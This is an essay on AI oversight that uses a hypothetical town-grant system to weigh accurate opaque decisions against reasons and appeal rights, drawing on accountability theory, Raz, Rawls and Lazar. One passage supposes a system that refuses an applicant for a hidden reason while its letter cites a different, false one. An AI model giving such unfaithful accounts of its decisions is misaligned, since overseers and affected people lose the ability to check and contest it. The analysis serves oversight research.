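# Are Correct Outcomes Enough? Reasons and Contestability in the Oversight of AI

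## What it means for an agent to answer to a principal

Ministers make decisions on behalf of parliaments, and trustees on behalf of beneficiaries. AI systems now do similar work for companies and public bodies. Whoever delegates decisions needs some way to oversee them, and there are two broad views of what makes oversight good. On the outcome-based view, oversight succeeds if the decisions are reliably right, whether or not anyone can follow their grounds (the facts, rules and value judgements behind them). On the procedural view, people must also be able to understand, question or contest those grounds. This disagreement is much older than AI, and much of the best thinking about it comes from law, political theory and the study of public administration.

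The principal is the person or body in whose name and by whose authority an agent decides. The executor is the agent, human or AI, that decides or acts for the principal. A person affected is someone the decision is about, who may also be a principal.

### The grant case

In this hypothetical case, a town council gives grants for home repairs and has to decide 10,000 applications a year. It hands the decisions to an AI executor and can choose between two systems. System A is right 98% of the time but gives no reasons, so the council and the applicant see only "granted" or "refused". System B is right 95% of the time, gives reasons and allows appeals. The councillors are the principals, and the applicants are the people affected.

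"Right" here means that the decision matches what the council's own criteria require, given the true facts about the house and the household. The case stipulates the two percentages, which a real council would have to find out.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes two uses of the word "accountable". It can be praise for officials who behave openly, fairly and responsively, or it can describe an arrangement in which somebody can call an official to account afterwards. An official can deserve the praise even when nobody is in a position to check, and an evasive official can work within a well-designed arrangement. So even if System A serves the town admirably, the council may not be able to hold it to account.

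In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

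In practice this has three steps. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, providing data on tasks, outcomes or procedures and often, especially when something has gone wrong, explanations and justifications. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still get people redress. Consequences must at least be possible, though, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. For a similar reason, he holds that transparency is not the same as accountability. If System B posted its grounds on a website but no particular body was responsible for examining them, the council would have only transparency.

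The political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability differently, into answerability and enforcement. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, quote his definition, on which A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its actions and decisions, justify them, and suffer punishment for misconduct. Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those entitled to question it. Enforcement is rewarding good conduct and punishing bad. Some institutions supply only one of the two. Journalists, as Lührmann and colleagues point out, can expose misconduct but cannot penalise it, while elections mainly supply enforcement.

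If System A correctly outputs the single word "refused", it tells the council the outcome, which meets a small part of Bovens's first step, but it doesn't explain or justify the decision. The questioning step is also missing, because a councillor who asks why will get no reply. The council can still pass judgement and impose consequences, but only on the system as a whole, by reviewing a year of results and dropping it. In Schedler's terms, this is enforcement without answerability, much like voters removing a government on its record. A defender of System A can fairly say that democracies routinely rely on this kind of control, but voters also have legislatures and newspapers that ask questions between elections.

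Whether enforcement alone counts as accountability depends on whose definition we use. Schedler thought that one or two of his elements could be absent. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, is stricter, and counts only the right to punish an agent for failing to explain its decisions as essential. The right to punish the agent for the content of those decisions is extra leverage, which many ombudsmen, for example, do not have. By Lindberg's standard, a council that can cancel System A for poor results but cannot demand an account from it lacks the essential part of accountability.

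All of the steps are available with System B, although the consequences look unusual because a fine has no effect on software. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, and a successful appeal blocks or amends the system's decision.

Applicants may not have the same claims as councillors. Lindberg warns against assuming that the people a decision affects are the ones with the right to call the decision-maker to account. The forum also need not be a principal. Bovens gives the example of courts, which hear complaints against officials to whom they never delegated anything. Giving reasons to the council and giving reasons to a disappointed applicant therefore need separate arguments, and one could succeed even if the other failed.

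### Four things an overseer might have

Discussions of "oversight" tend to conflate four different things a principal can have: correct results, knowledge that the results are correct, an understanding of the reasons, and the power to contest them.

The council can get right results without knowing that they are right. System A would be right 98% of the time even if nobody had ever checked. To know that the results are right, the council needs evidence, but this need not include the grounds for the decisions. The council might, for example, send surveyors to reinspect a sample of houses and compare their findings with the verdicts.

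A councillor grasps the grounds of a decision when she can follow which rule the executor applied, what it took the facts to be and how it weighed them. She can grasp the grounds of a wrong decision too, and will often see the mistake in them, such as a household of five entered as a household of two.

Contestability is the power to challenge a decision with evidence or argument and have it reconsidered, with a real chance of change. People can have this power even when they poorly understand the grounds for the decision. For example, the council could let anyone System A turned down ask an officer for a fresh look, though the applicant would be guessing at what to argue. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision has to preserve, explains that contestability depends on the record because nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that went unrecorded. It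 adds that a good record doesn't create a right to contest or a procedure for doing so. An applicant may see from her refusal letter that the system has her income wrong and still find that no office will accept her payslips.

The outcome-based view requires correct results and enough knowledge of them to rely on the executor with confidence. Its supporters may still value understanding the grounds for those results, or having the power to contest them, as a means to that end. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, similarly defines human oversight as effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms. Procedural views also require an understanding of the grounds or the power to contest them, but differ about which matters more and who should have it.

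### Explanation and justification

Bovens's actor must both explain and justify. An explanation describes how or why a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that show the decision to be acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. *Record Sufficiency* takes this distinction from earlier work on algorithmic decisions, including work by Henin and Le Métayer. They argue that an algorithmic decision system is not legitimate just because it is explainable, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability.

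Suppose System B refuses a household whose income is above the council's limit, but does so because of a pattern of past refusals in that street. The household's income justifies the refusal, so the decision is correct, but a councillor who learned how the system reached it would still be alarmed. If the letter to the applicant cites her income as the cause, it offers a sound justification but a false explanation. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the decision, would have mentioned the street. Conversely, an executor can faithfully explain in full how it reached a decision and thereby show that nothing justifies it.

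Legal theorists have long distinguished the "context of discovery", the internal process of reaching a result, from the "context of justification", in which one gives others persuasive reasons for it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through an example from credit scoring, argues that legal justification is the proper standard for protecting people's rights, partly because AI models reach their conclusions so differently from humans. It also observes that a language model could use the file on a credit case to write a justification that seems convincing. That would give a rejected borrower specific reasons to dispute, but it is also a little worrying, because a justification written afterwards might read just as well whatever had determined the score.

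It can also be unclear what is being justified. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" only for whether it is defensible to use a model at all, across everyone it might judge, and contrasts this with a challenge to one decision. Such a justification may be epistemic, about how reliable the output is, or moral, about matters like fairness and legitimacy. The 98% figure is a strong epistemic justification for adopting System A, and it even gives a particular applicant some reason to believe that she was rightly refused. But it contains nothing about her roof or her income that she could dispute.

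### Three kinds of procedural justice

How much a procedure matters depends partly on whether there is a right result to find. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three possibilities, and his classification is now standard in these debates.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates perfect procedural justice with the division of a cake. Several people want equal shares, so one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece after the others have picked. Because the cutter wants as much as possible, he makes the slices equal. The example has a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought this combination rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

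A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The standard for a correct verdict is again independent of the procedure, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, and a court that follows the law carefully may still convict an innocent man.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. But the bets must actually take place. A distribution is not fair just because fair gambling could have produced it, since fair gambling could have produced almost any distribution. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, a fair gamble makes its outcome just, whereas in dividing a cake or holding a trial,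 the procedure is just because its outcomes are.

Both of the council's systems are imperfect procedures in this sense. The grant criteria supply the independent standard, without which "right 98% of the time" would have no meaning. If the council had instead drawn lots among equally eligible households, no executor could have replaced the draw by working out who ought to win. Cases between these two are harder. If the criteria tell the executor to weigh a family's hardship against the decay of a historic building, reasonable councillors will disagree, and there may be no right answer until someone with authority decides. In that case, an accuracy figure would cover only some of the 10,000 decisions. A supporter of the outcome-based view can reply that some weighings are still plainly better than others.

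The rivals to the outcome-based view may apply to imperfect procedures too, though, and not only to pure ones. Rawls himself describes trial rules as serving the truth in ways consistent with "the other ends of the law", so a trial may also have to meet demands unrelated to accuracy.

### When the executor is abler than the overseer

A councillor who doubted a grant decision could visit the house and read the rules. People have no such check for many of the tasks they give to AI systems. Research on scalable oversight studies how people, usually with AI help, can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions that show how the concern has grown. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues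 were writing about systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes one proposed method, debate, in which AI agents argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Other methods give the weaker overseer more computing power or check an AI system's reasoning step by step. Researchers have begun to test such methods, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that debate and extra computation might not scale to superhuman systems.

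*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price with the point that asking humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance is close to a paradox. If the executor makes better decisions than the overseer, every successful challenge risks replacing a right decision with a wrong one, so protecting reliable results seems to matter most. But the same gap in ability makes it harder for the overseer to tell whether the results are right. It can also bring opacity, where nobody can follow a system's grounds because they are secret, too complex or not in terms that are meaningful to humans.

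Greater ability may also not give an agent the right to decide. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) holds, in a passage marked as opinion, that an AI agent lacks this right even if it foresees the consequences of a choice better than every engineer, because the choice trades off costs, risks and obligations for which the project's owners answer. In the council's case, a system might forecast better than any surveyor which roofs will fail this winter, but someone must still decide whether roofs take priority over boilers, and the forecast does not determine who that is.

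## The case that reliably right outcomes are enough

Political philosophers developed the outcome-based view while asking what gives anybody the right to govern, long before anyone applied it to software. Recent arguments for opaque AI systems follow much the same reasoning.

### Judging governments by their results

Instrumentalists about political power hold that a society should have whichever system of government would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. Arneson (2019) defends this view in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* and applies it to democracy too. Governments force people to obey, and his earlier article *Debate* argues that when a democracy does so legitimately, it is because democracy produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. He is therefore sceptical that people have a basic right to a vote, as the title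 of *The Supposed Right to a Democratic Say* (2009) suggests.

Instrumentalists always compare a system with the available alternatives. Arneson says that to defend an undemocratic regime for Canada, it would be enough to show that its results, however miserable, would be slightly better than those of any other system Canada could adopt. By the same reasoning, the 98% accuracy in the grant case matters only because the alternatives do worse. If System A were right 60% of the time and every alternative 55%, an instrumentalist would still choose System A.

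Arneson leaves open what counts as a good result. It could be people's well-being, a fair distribution of resources, or a society whose members relate to one another as equals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny values democracy because it is part of what makes people social equals. Arneson replies that social equality can be treated as a result, and that democracy may not produce the most of it. He imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where everyone is free to vote and speak, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics. A leader without rivals might conceivably achieve more social equality by keeping everyone else equal. On Kolodny's account, though, unavoidable inequalities are less bad when everyone has equal influence over their terms. Arneson accepts that if we gave this point enormous weight, a nondemocratic regime could hardly ever do better than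 democracy, but he finds so much weight implausible.

Arneson's flexibility could leave little difference between the outcome-based view and its rivals. Once equal standing counts as a result, the power to question an official who turned you down might count as one too, and System B's appeals would then be among its good results. For the views to remain distinct, "right" has to mean only what it means in the grant case, that a decision matches the council's criteria.

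### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could have a duty to submit to someone else's judgement. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already had reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, he later modified parts of the account and defended it against critics.

The normal justification thesis is at the centre of Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) reproduces the thesis's 1986 wording. According to the thesis, the normal way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he treats the first person's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.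 Those reasons do not include the directives themselves.

In the grant case, the reasons that already apply to the council are its own criteria and the facts about each house. Suppose its officers would decide 90% of applications correctly. The council would then comply better with those reasons by treating System A's verdicts as binding, so System A passes Raz's test, if an AI system can have authority at all. System B, at 95%, passes too, but System A serves the council better because it makes 300 more correct decisions a year.

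For Raz, a binding directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh, so the subject should not treat it as one more consideration alongside them. Some arithmetic shows why this can be sensible. If the officers and System A make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 1,160 of the 10,000 applications. System A will be right on 980 of those and the officers on 180, so officers who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would end up with 800 fewer right decisions. They would gain only if they could pick out the 180, and a bare "refused" gives them very little information for doing so.

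Raz also accepted what he calls opaque reasons, which someone could state in full without revealing why the action is worth doing. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member can have a reason to obey the ban without seeing its point, provided the board is better placed than she is to manage the marina.

But grounds also matter to Raz. His dependence thesis holds that authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. An executor that refused an ineligible household because other households in its street had been refused would reach the right answer but violate the thesis. The service conception therefore supports System A only if the system's verdicts rest mainly on the council's criteria.

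Raz's critics deny that better compliance is enough for authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that it is the wrong kind of reason. A saver might do best by following an investment adviser's every instruction, but that doesn't give the adviser a right to her obedience. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis also fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. These objections seem stronger against the idea that accuracy could entitle System A to rule the town than against a council that keeps its authority and chooses to rely on the system.

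The thesis also fits applicants poorly. It justifies authority over a person by the reasons that apply to that person, and a family with a leaking roof is not responsible for administering the council's budget. Raz's thesis gives the council a reason to defer to System A, but it is much less clear what reason it gives the family.

### Where deciding for oneself counts for more

Raz himself set a limit he called the independence condition. Authority is legitimate only on matters where conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself. A yacht club member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board make the rule about them. If the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over it even though the board would decide better. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, since many people would refuse to let a matchmaker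 choose for them, even one with a better record than their own.

When the council asks whether a particular roof counts as dangerous, it needs the right answer, and it hardly matters who gives it. Dividing the money between roofs and boilers is closer to the kind of decision people elect councillors to make. The independence condition would plausibly allow System A to decide whether a roof is dangerous but not how to divide the money. However, Raz's condition concerns a person deciding for herself, and extending it to an elected body requires a further argument about self-government.

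There is also no formula for drawing the line. Raz concedes that the value of conforming to reason and the value of using one's own judgement may be incommensurate, in which case it is "undetermined" whether someone is subject to authority. He calls this result uncomfortable, but Placani thinks it is worse, because people in that position cannot know whether the authority meets the condition.

### Medicine without mechanisms

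The best-known argument for opaque AI comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that such recommendations can be effective even though they reflect experience of benefit rather than causal knowledge. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen et al., 2022) adds the example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why.

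London also thinks explanations can do harm. Doctors have injured patients by choosing treatments based on theories that turned out to be false. He argues that randomised trials are a better guide, and that we should likewise choose algorithms by testing how well they perform. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they do not need.

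London directs this argument at fields where people don't know the underlying causes, and a grant scheme is only partly like that. Nobody fully understands which roofs will fail, but the council wrote the income limit itself. The argument also depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reports that empirical studies have not found a clear inverse relation between the two. London gives no reason to prefer an opaque system when an explainable one is just as accurate.

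Véliz and colleagues, quoted by Pierce and colleagues, give the best reply to the aspirin analogy. They argue that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many black-box algorithms change as they receive new information. They also argue that how aspirin works is a natural fact, whereas "how algorithms work depends on us".

A defender of London can answer the point about change. An old trial of aspirin still applies to aspirin today, whereas a trial of System A may not apply after the developer retrains it. The council could freeze the version it tested and run a new trial before accepting any update. The other half of the reply is harder to answer. No one decided how aspirin would work, so no one can justify it. But people chose System A's training data and what the system should optimise, and they could have chosen differently. Someone is therefore in a position to answer for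 System A, although this doesn't make it unreliable.

Buijsman objects in the 2023 paper that London compares the wrong things. Lithium is a treatment, while a diagnostic algorithm makes or supports a decision, and doctors can explain their decisions even when they can't explain how a drug works. A psychiatrist can say that she prescribed lithium because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. London could respond that this explanation also relies on a track record, and that the council can cite System A's track record in the same way. But the psychiatrist can also say what about this patient made lithium appropriate, while the council can say only that its system is usually right.

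Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They think accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, as long as researchers keep looking for causal explanations that will improve the care of future patients.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

In 2021, Durán and Jongsma based the appeal to track records on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight without being able to explain how it works. Durán and Jongsma call their version for AI "computational reliabilism". In an example that Buijsman quotes in the 2026 paper, doctors can justifiably trust a recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system that recommended it is reliable.

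Reliability here requires more than a good test score. The algorithm must be specified, coded, maintained and used in line with what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come from formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and established research practice. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical accuracy test, it would not be reliable in this sense, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

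That verdict on the face-reading system seems correct, but to reach it, an overseer has to know what the system bases its scores on as well as how accurate they are. This is easy with the face reader because photographs are its only input. System A receives an application file that includes a street name and perhaps a surname, and the council cannot tell from the 98% figure whether the system relies on facts that an expert would accept. So computational reliabilism may require more insight into System A than the council has.

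Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot do what its supporters want. Anyone who uses a second program to show how a black-box algorithm works needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. If that reason comes from a third program, the third program needs justifying too. Buijsman replies that this regress is avoidable, because explanation tools are often not black boxes themselves, and some of them correctly report part of an algorithm's behaviour. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. He grants that existing tools do not make black-box algorithms transparent, but this does not prove that transparency is impossible. According to Pierce and colleagues, even Durán and Jongsma think that giving up explanation altogether would defeat much of the purpose of using AI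 in medicine.

Being justified in believing an output is also different from being entitled to act on it. In the 2026 paper, Buijsman separates epistemic justification, which is about belief, from normative justification, which is about whether anyone may use the system when the stakes are high. A council could be fully justified in believing that an applicant is ineligible and still owe her something before it turns her away, and reliabilism was never meant to settle whether it does.

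### Doing without interpretability

Krishnan (2020) asked what people want interpretability for, and argued that they can usually achieve those goals by other means. Buijsman goes through her three main examples.

One is justification. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, answers that on a reliabilist theory people can have it without any insight into the algorithm. Buijsman replies that a system that is accurate overall will do worse on unusual inputs, and an overseer would like to know which particular outputs to doubt. Krishnan would probably point out that software can flag unusual inputs without explaining anything. But it can't distinguish the unusual cases the system handled sensibly from those it got badly wrong. In the grant case, this is the problem of finding the officers' 180. As Buijsman says, whether explanations would help people find them is partly an empirical question.

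Krishnan is more persuasive about discrimination. To find out whether System A treats a group of applicants unfairly, the council can compare refusal rates, examine the training data and test the system with invented applications that differ in a single respect. Developers can also correct many biases without knowing how the model reaches its outputs. Buijsman largely agrees, adding only that such measures may not catch everything and that explanations could help. Krishnan allows that interpretability may be one useful tool among many. Discrimination is probably the strongest case for the outcome-based view, because it is often a pattern across many decisions that no explanation of a single refusal would reveal.

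Krishnan's remaining example is reconciling human and machine judgement, where she says what matters is whether the two rely on the same indicators. If an officer has visited the house and the system has used only tax records, their agreement is strong evidence. With the error rates assumed earlier, and if their mistakes are independent, a verdict they agree on is right about 99.8% of the time. If both have read the same payslips, their agreement mostly shows that the officer reads payslips well. Testers can often work out which features a system tracks without following its calculations.

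This is less helpful when the two disagree. If the officer and the system reach opposite conclusions from the same payslips, knowing that they used the same evidence doesn't show which of them misread it. Buijsman observes that if two people disagreed, we would ask each for their reasons and see whose made more sense. The outcome-based answer is to side with whichever has the better record. That policy will do well over many cases, but it will adopt every mistake the better party makes, even when a short explanation would have exposed it.

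### Judging opaque systems by what they do

Elanor Taylor (2023) reaches the outcome-based view by a different route. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, she begins with what people hope to gain from explanations of automated decisions. They want to check that a decision was fair, to protect their autonomy by learning what they could change, and to see whether a system harms society more widely. She takes these aims seriously, but concludes that they require a kind of explanation that automated systems often cannot provide.

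On Taylor's account, an explanation of a decision identifies factors that made a difference to it. Suppose a bank's system rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That may be enough for the applicant, who now knows what to work on. But someone checking for fairness will also want to know the reason for using that factor. Loan history might be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might only be a sign of wealth, in which case using it could entrench inequality. In a complex model even the factors may be inaccessible, and Taylor doubts whether it makes sense to ask software for its reasons at all. She compares this to asking a cloud to explain why it rained on her.

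Taylor proposes judging decisions by their effects. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, and nobody has to discover what produced the pattern. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. A real strength of the proposal is that an institution could not excuse a harmful pattern by pointing to its good intentions or to a model that no one understands. Taylor also challenges the idea of a right to explanation, as do Karlan and Kugelberg.

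The comparison with a cloud is less convincing when someone has chosen the opacity. Taylor applies her approach to companies that keep their procedures secret, and says that we could reasonably ask for their reasons if they became more open. But this gives companies some incentive to stay secret. A bank that uses an opaque model also chose to use it, and can explain that choice even if it can't explain the model.

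Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all her original aims. It should work well for detecting social harm, because such harm consists of outcomes. Autonomy is harder to serve, because an applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies will learn little from the refusal rates for the whole town. Taylor says a developed version of the proposal would have to show how information about outcomes can help such people.

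### The double standard

Another argument is that demanding explanations is self-defeating. Robbins (2019), as Buijsman recounts, says that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. But a council that knew this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. We can tell whether someone drives well or has correctly identified a cat, but it is very hard to state exactly what makes something a cat. Similarly, a surveyor might recognise a good reason for calling a roof dangerous without being able to list all such reasons in advance.

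This answer has a weakness, because it concedes that human judgement is opaque too. If experts cannot fully state how they reach their conclusions, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine for the same failing. Pierce and colleagues describe this argument in medicine, where London and others see no reason to require of AI what nobody requires of physicians. Taylor makes the related point that a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers.

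The argument works well against the demand that a machine fully explain its own workings, since no human can do that. It is weaker as a defence of giving no reasons. Robbins notes that nobody has to explain a craving for Chinese food, but a person who hits someone owes an explanation because the act affects somebody else. If a council officer would have to give reasons for refusing a grant, equal treatment requires the same of System A. An officer's reasons may be incomplete, but a colleague can still question them and sometimes find a mistake.

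Some philosophers think the standard for machines should be higher. Taylor cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that automated systems should be more transparent than humans. She also cites Seth Lazar, who holds that automated decisions intensify existing relations of power, so the people who authorise that power must be able to determine whether its use is legitimate. Scale also matters, because a fault in System A could affect all 10,000 files, while one officer's odd prejudice affects only the files on her desk. A defender of System A can reply that scale also makes faults easier to find, since 10,000 decisions by one system provide much better statistics than a few hundred by each of thirty officers. That is true of common faults, but a rare one may affect too few households to show up in the figures.

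### What the view must assume

All of these arguments depend on a standard of correctness that the people concerned accept, and even medicine does not always have one. Pierce and colleagues cite a review by Van Acker and colleagues, who found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury, a rapid decline in kidney function, among algorithms that predict it. Two such algorithms could each be 95% accurate while predicting different things, and a doctor who saw only the label would not know which treatment it called for. Pierce and colleagues conclude that clear definitions are essential even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

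In politics, people disagree about values as well as definitions. Placani complains that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" to which authorities are supposed to help people conform, and that people with different values and traditions will understand it differently. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, argues that a political system is justified by its tendency to make good decisions, but that the assessment must be impartial between conceptions of justice. In practice this favours systems that promote the knowledge and moral motivation of decision-makers. The solution is attractive, but it shifts attention from the decisions to the people who make them, and it offers no way to calculate that a system is right 98% of the time. The council can calculate such a figure for grants that depend on an income limit, but it may not be able to when the criteria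 require a judgement between hardship and heritage.

The view must also assume that overseers can know when an executor meets the standard. For Raz, an authority is legitimate only if people can form reliable beliefs that it passes his tests, because otherwise their trust in it is "haphazard". Placani sees a tension between this condition and Raz's claim that directives replace the reasons behind them, because a subject who may not act on those reasons, or perhaps even consult them, will struggle to tell whether the authority is following them well. The council could ease the tension by having officers decide a sample of applications independently, which would cost money and require officers who can still do the work. It would also have to measure the right thing, because, as Buijsman objects in the 2026 paper, a system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the people who use it.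 On Raz's terms, if a real council could not find out that System A was right 98% of the time, the system would have no legitimate authority over the council's decisions, even if the figure were true.

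## The case that those who delegate power are owed reasons

Raz's condition concerns how well an authority decides. Lazar (2022) sets a stricter one in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that people who authorise others to govern them must be able to tell whether those others are entitled to the power and use it properly. A record of good results can't show either, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

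### Lazar's argument

Lazar says one person has power over another when she can shape his prospects, options or attitudes and he can't do the same to her. People govern when they settle, apply and enforce the norms an institution runs on. The argument covers high-stakes governing power, so it applies to a benefits office but hardly to a program that suggests recipes. Lazar also counts a social media platform's decisions to demote posts as high stakes, because each may matter little but together they can shape public debate.

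Such power needs defending even when it does good, because it is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs. A full defence has to say what the power is for, how its holders use it and who they are. In the grant case, paying the right households answers the "what" question. The "how" question is whether public rules limit the council, whether it treats like cases alike and whether anyone can challenge it. The "who" question is whether the people deciding have a right to decide, which in Lazar's view comes from democratic authorisation. He rejects the idea, for which he cites Arneson, that competence alone gives someone this right.

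Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain people before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Northpointe could have made COMPAS more accurate without giving anyone a reason why a software company should have that influence.

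The next premise, the publicity requirement, is that members of the governed community must be able to determine that those in power are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. One reason is that people can't hold officials to rules unless they can find out whether the officials broke them. Lazar also argues that social relations consist partly of how people understand them, so people who can't tell whether officials treat them as equals don't have an equal relationship with those officials.

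Lazar also argues from consent. Consent has doubtful moral force if the person giving it doesn't know what she is consenting to. Other people may need to know that she has consented, and she must be able to withdraw her consent. Lazar thinks the same is true when a community authorises someone to govern. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but you can't know whether the stranger is a constable. He concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

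These arguments vary in strength. The example of the constables shows that people must be able to check who holds power, but the council could meet that demand by recording in the minutes that it adopted System A. The argument from equality is easier to dispute. An employer who secretly pays everyone the same still seems to treat her staff equally in that respect, even though they can't confirm it. The argument from accountability is the strongest. Some of the rules that bind the council are about how to decide, so the council has a reason to want to know how System A decides as well as who appointed it.

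### What the explanation has to cover

Lazar wants to know which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people made the choices that led to it. He also wants the decision's authorisation to be traceable back to the public. He does not ask for a technical account of how a model's calculations work.

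Two of his examples illustrate what such an explanation can reveal. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, and a lawsuit showed that it had averaged their incomes under a rule it should not have used. In the second example, governments have left copyright enforcement to digital platforms, which remove material that may infringe. The platforms remove too much in order to avoid liability, and so in effect rewrite copyright law without anyone's permission.

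System A could pass several of these tests. The council could publish the rules it gave the developer and the data the developer used. It could also use invented applications to check whether the system treats like cases alike. But Lazar also wants decision-makers to reach the right decision for the right reasons. System A does badly on this test because the council can't tell whether the system refused a family because of its income or the street it lives on. Since Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, this makes the system's decisions less legitimate without making them worthless.

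He makes a similar point in reply to the objection that human decisions are opaque too. An institution can report what procedure its officials followed, what evidence they considered and what rationale they gave, all without access to the officials' thoughts.

### Acting in someone else's name

Lazar makes a further argument about executors in particular. When a proxy acts in our name and with our resources, he represents us. If he relies on a set of values, that implies that we endorse them, and we share responsibility for what he does. We therefore need to know what those values are so that we can reject them.

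Designers of automated systems make many value judgements that are easy to miss. System A makes 200 wrong decisions a year. These could all be refusals of families who qualified, or all be payments to households that did not. A developer who trains the system only to be right as often as possible has decided that the two mistakes are equally bad. Many councillors would disagree, yet the town will blame the council for the system's mistakes.

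A supporter of the outcome-based view can answer that the council would discover the pattern by checking a sample of results, and in this example it would. But the council could not count errors this way when the system weighs hardship against heritage. It could learn something from figures on who received the money, but it would still have to guess at the principle behind the decisions.

Hiring a lawyer does not mean endorsing all the lawyer's opinions, so we should attribute to a principal only the values on which the decision depends. Lazar considers whether these must also be values that no member of the community could reasonably reject, but thinks it probably matters more that they are on the public record, where people can object to them.

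### The horoscope

Lazar supports this argument with an analogy. One person bases every decision on her horoscope and, by chance, prospers. Another makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar judges that the first person is less self-determining than the second, and that a community is likewise less self-determining when it has no idea why its proxies decide as they do.

That seems right about the horoscope reader, but she both lacks an understanding of her choices and has no good reason to trust their source. A council with sound evidence of System A's accuracy has only the first problem.

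To separate the two, suppose she follows a financial adviser whose record she has checked over twenty years. She can explain why she takes the advice, but not why the adviser picked a particular fund. She seems much more in control of her life than the horoscope reader, and arguably no less than a neighbour who picks his own funds badly. Something would still be missing if the adviser also decided when she should retire and how much to leave to her children. Those choices depend on what she cares about, and she would be living by priorities she had never seen.

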